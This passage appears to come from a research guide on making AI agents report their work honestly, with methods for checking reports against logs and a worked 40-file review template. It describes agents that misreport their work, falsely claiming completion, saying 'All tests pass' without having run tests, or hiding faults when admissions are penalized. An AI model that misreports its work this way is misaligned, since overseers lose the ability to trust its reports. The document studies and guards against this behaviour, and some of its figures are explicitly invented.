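The self-report should not affect the reward for the work. If each admission lowers that reward, the model earns more by hiding what it did. OpenAI's results show that confessions can become honest when the two are rewarded separately. Training on confidence scores gives some indirect support, since rewarding the scores separately improved them. The developer loses the simple option of penalizing misconduct the model admits, but can still penalize violations found by other means. Admissions could still lower the model's reward later if a product rejects work whenever the agent admits a fault and the developer then trains on the accepted work. This last risk is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

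Separate rewards still train the same weights, so teaching a model to confess could change how it does the main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches off during the main task, so training it can't change the main answer. The method requires adding weights to the model, which most users of commercial models can't do.

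### Revision and outside evidence

Agents should be able to correct a report, since they may notice a mistake late or learn of one from a check. But an agent that can overwrite its report can also replace an honest admission with a more flattering account, particularly if someone questions it. Keeping every version solves this with very little overhead. Agents could also update their plan whenever the work departs from it, so that the plan in the conversation matches what they did. This should help if reports do drift toward old plans. Both suggestions are inferences.

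The evidence for checking reports against an outside record is much stronger. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. With so few cases, the true share of false admissions could be as high as about 13%, but a developer with limited time should check claims of success first.

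A successful step is easy to mistake for a finished task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a branch that the user's pull request didn't track, and reported "Done". The check must therefore cover the result the user asked for as well as the actions the agent listed.

Software should compare the report with the log wherever it can, because a model doing the check may accept claims that a person would reject. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a model whether the logs supported each of 99 claims from agents' reports. It accepted 67% of them, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. One rejected claim was "All tests pass", written by an agent that hadn't run any tests.

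Some claims need judgement, such as whether the code solves the user's problem. For these, the developer can ask a model to look for faults instead of asking whether the work is correct. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, this reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered its estimates by almost the same amount on good and bad code, so it became less optimistic but no better at telling them apart. Claude lowered its estimates by 0.16 on bad code and 0.08 on good code, though this difference could be due to chance.

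### A template for one task

Suppose an agent has to review 40 files and report any defects.

| Stage | Where it happens | What the model writes | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | Separate call, before the work | The chance that an agent will cover all 40 files | The estimate, which the working agent never sees |
| Work | New conversation with a reporting tool | The review, and a report of anything that blocks it | A log of every tool call |
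| Late report | Same conversation, after the review | Files opened and not opened, instructions not followed, doubts, and evidence for each | Every version of the report |
| Separate check | Another new conversation | Faults in the review, found without reading the late report | Any mismatch between the report, the log and the check |

In one run, the early estimate might be 85%. The agent opens 31 files but reports that it reviewed all 40. The developer uses the log, without the estimate, to identify the nine missing files and sends them back to the agent. The early estimates are useful for planning. If they are usually low and usually right for large reviews, the developer can split such reviews before assigning them.

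A developer might instead want the early estimate at the top of the agent's conversation, for example to show it to the user. To test whether that would bend the late report, the developer can take 200 finished runs that had no early estimate and in which the agent skipped some files. The developer inserts a statement at the start of each one, leaves the work unchanged and has the model write only the late report again. The results might look like this:

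| Statement inserted before the work | Reports that falsely claim a complete review |
|---|---|
| "Chance that I will cover every file: 95%" | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| "Chance that I will cover every file: 40%" | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Neutral phrase of the same length | 94 of 200 (47%) |

The work is identical in all three conditions, so the 15-point difference between the first two must come from the stated level or from chance. Suppose 40 runs produced the false claim only after "95%" and 10 only after "40%". McNemar's statistic is (40 − 10)² ÷ (40 + 10) = 18, which is far too large for chance. In this invented case, a confident estimate makes the agent overstate its work later, which is a commitment effect.

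To test whether the estimate also changes the work, which the replay can't show, the developer assigns the same three statements at random to new runs and counts the files opened in each. The agent might open more files after "95%", which would make more of its claims of a complete review true. The developer should compare all the new runs, not only the incomplete ones, because the statement may affect which runs are incomplete.

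If the provider doesn't return the model's hidden reasoning, the developer can replay only the visible messages and tool calls, and the model may write a different report without that reasoning. The comparison is still fair because all three conditions lose the same reasoning, but the effect may be larger or smaller than in normal use.
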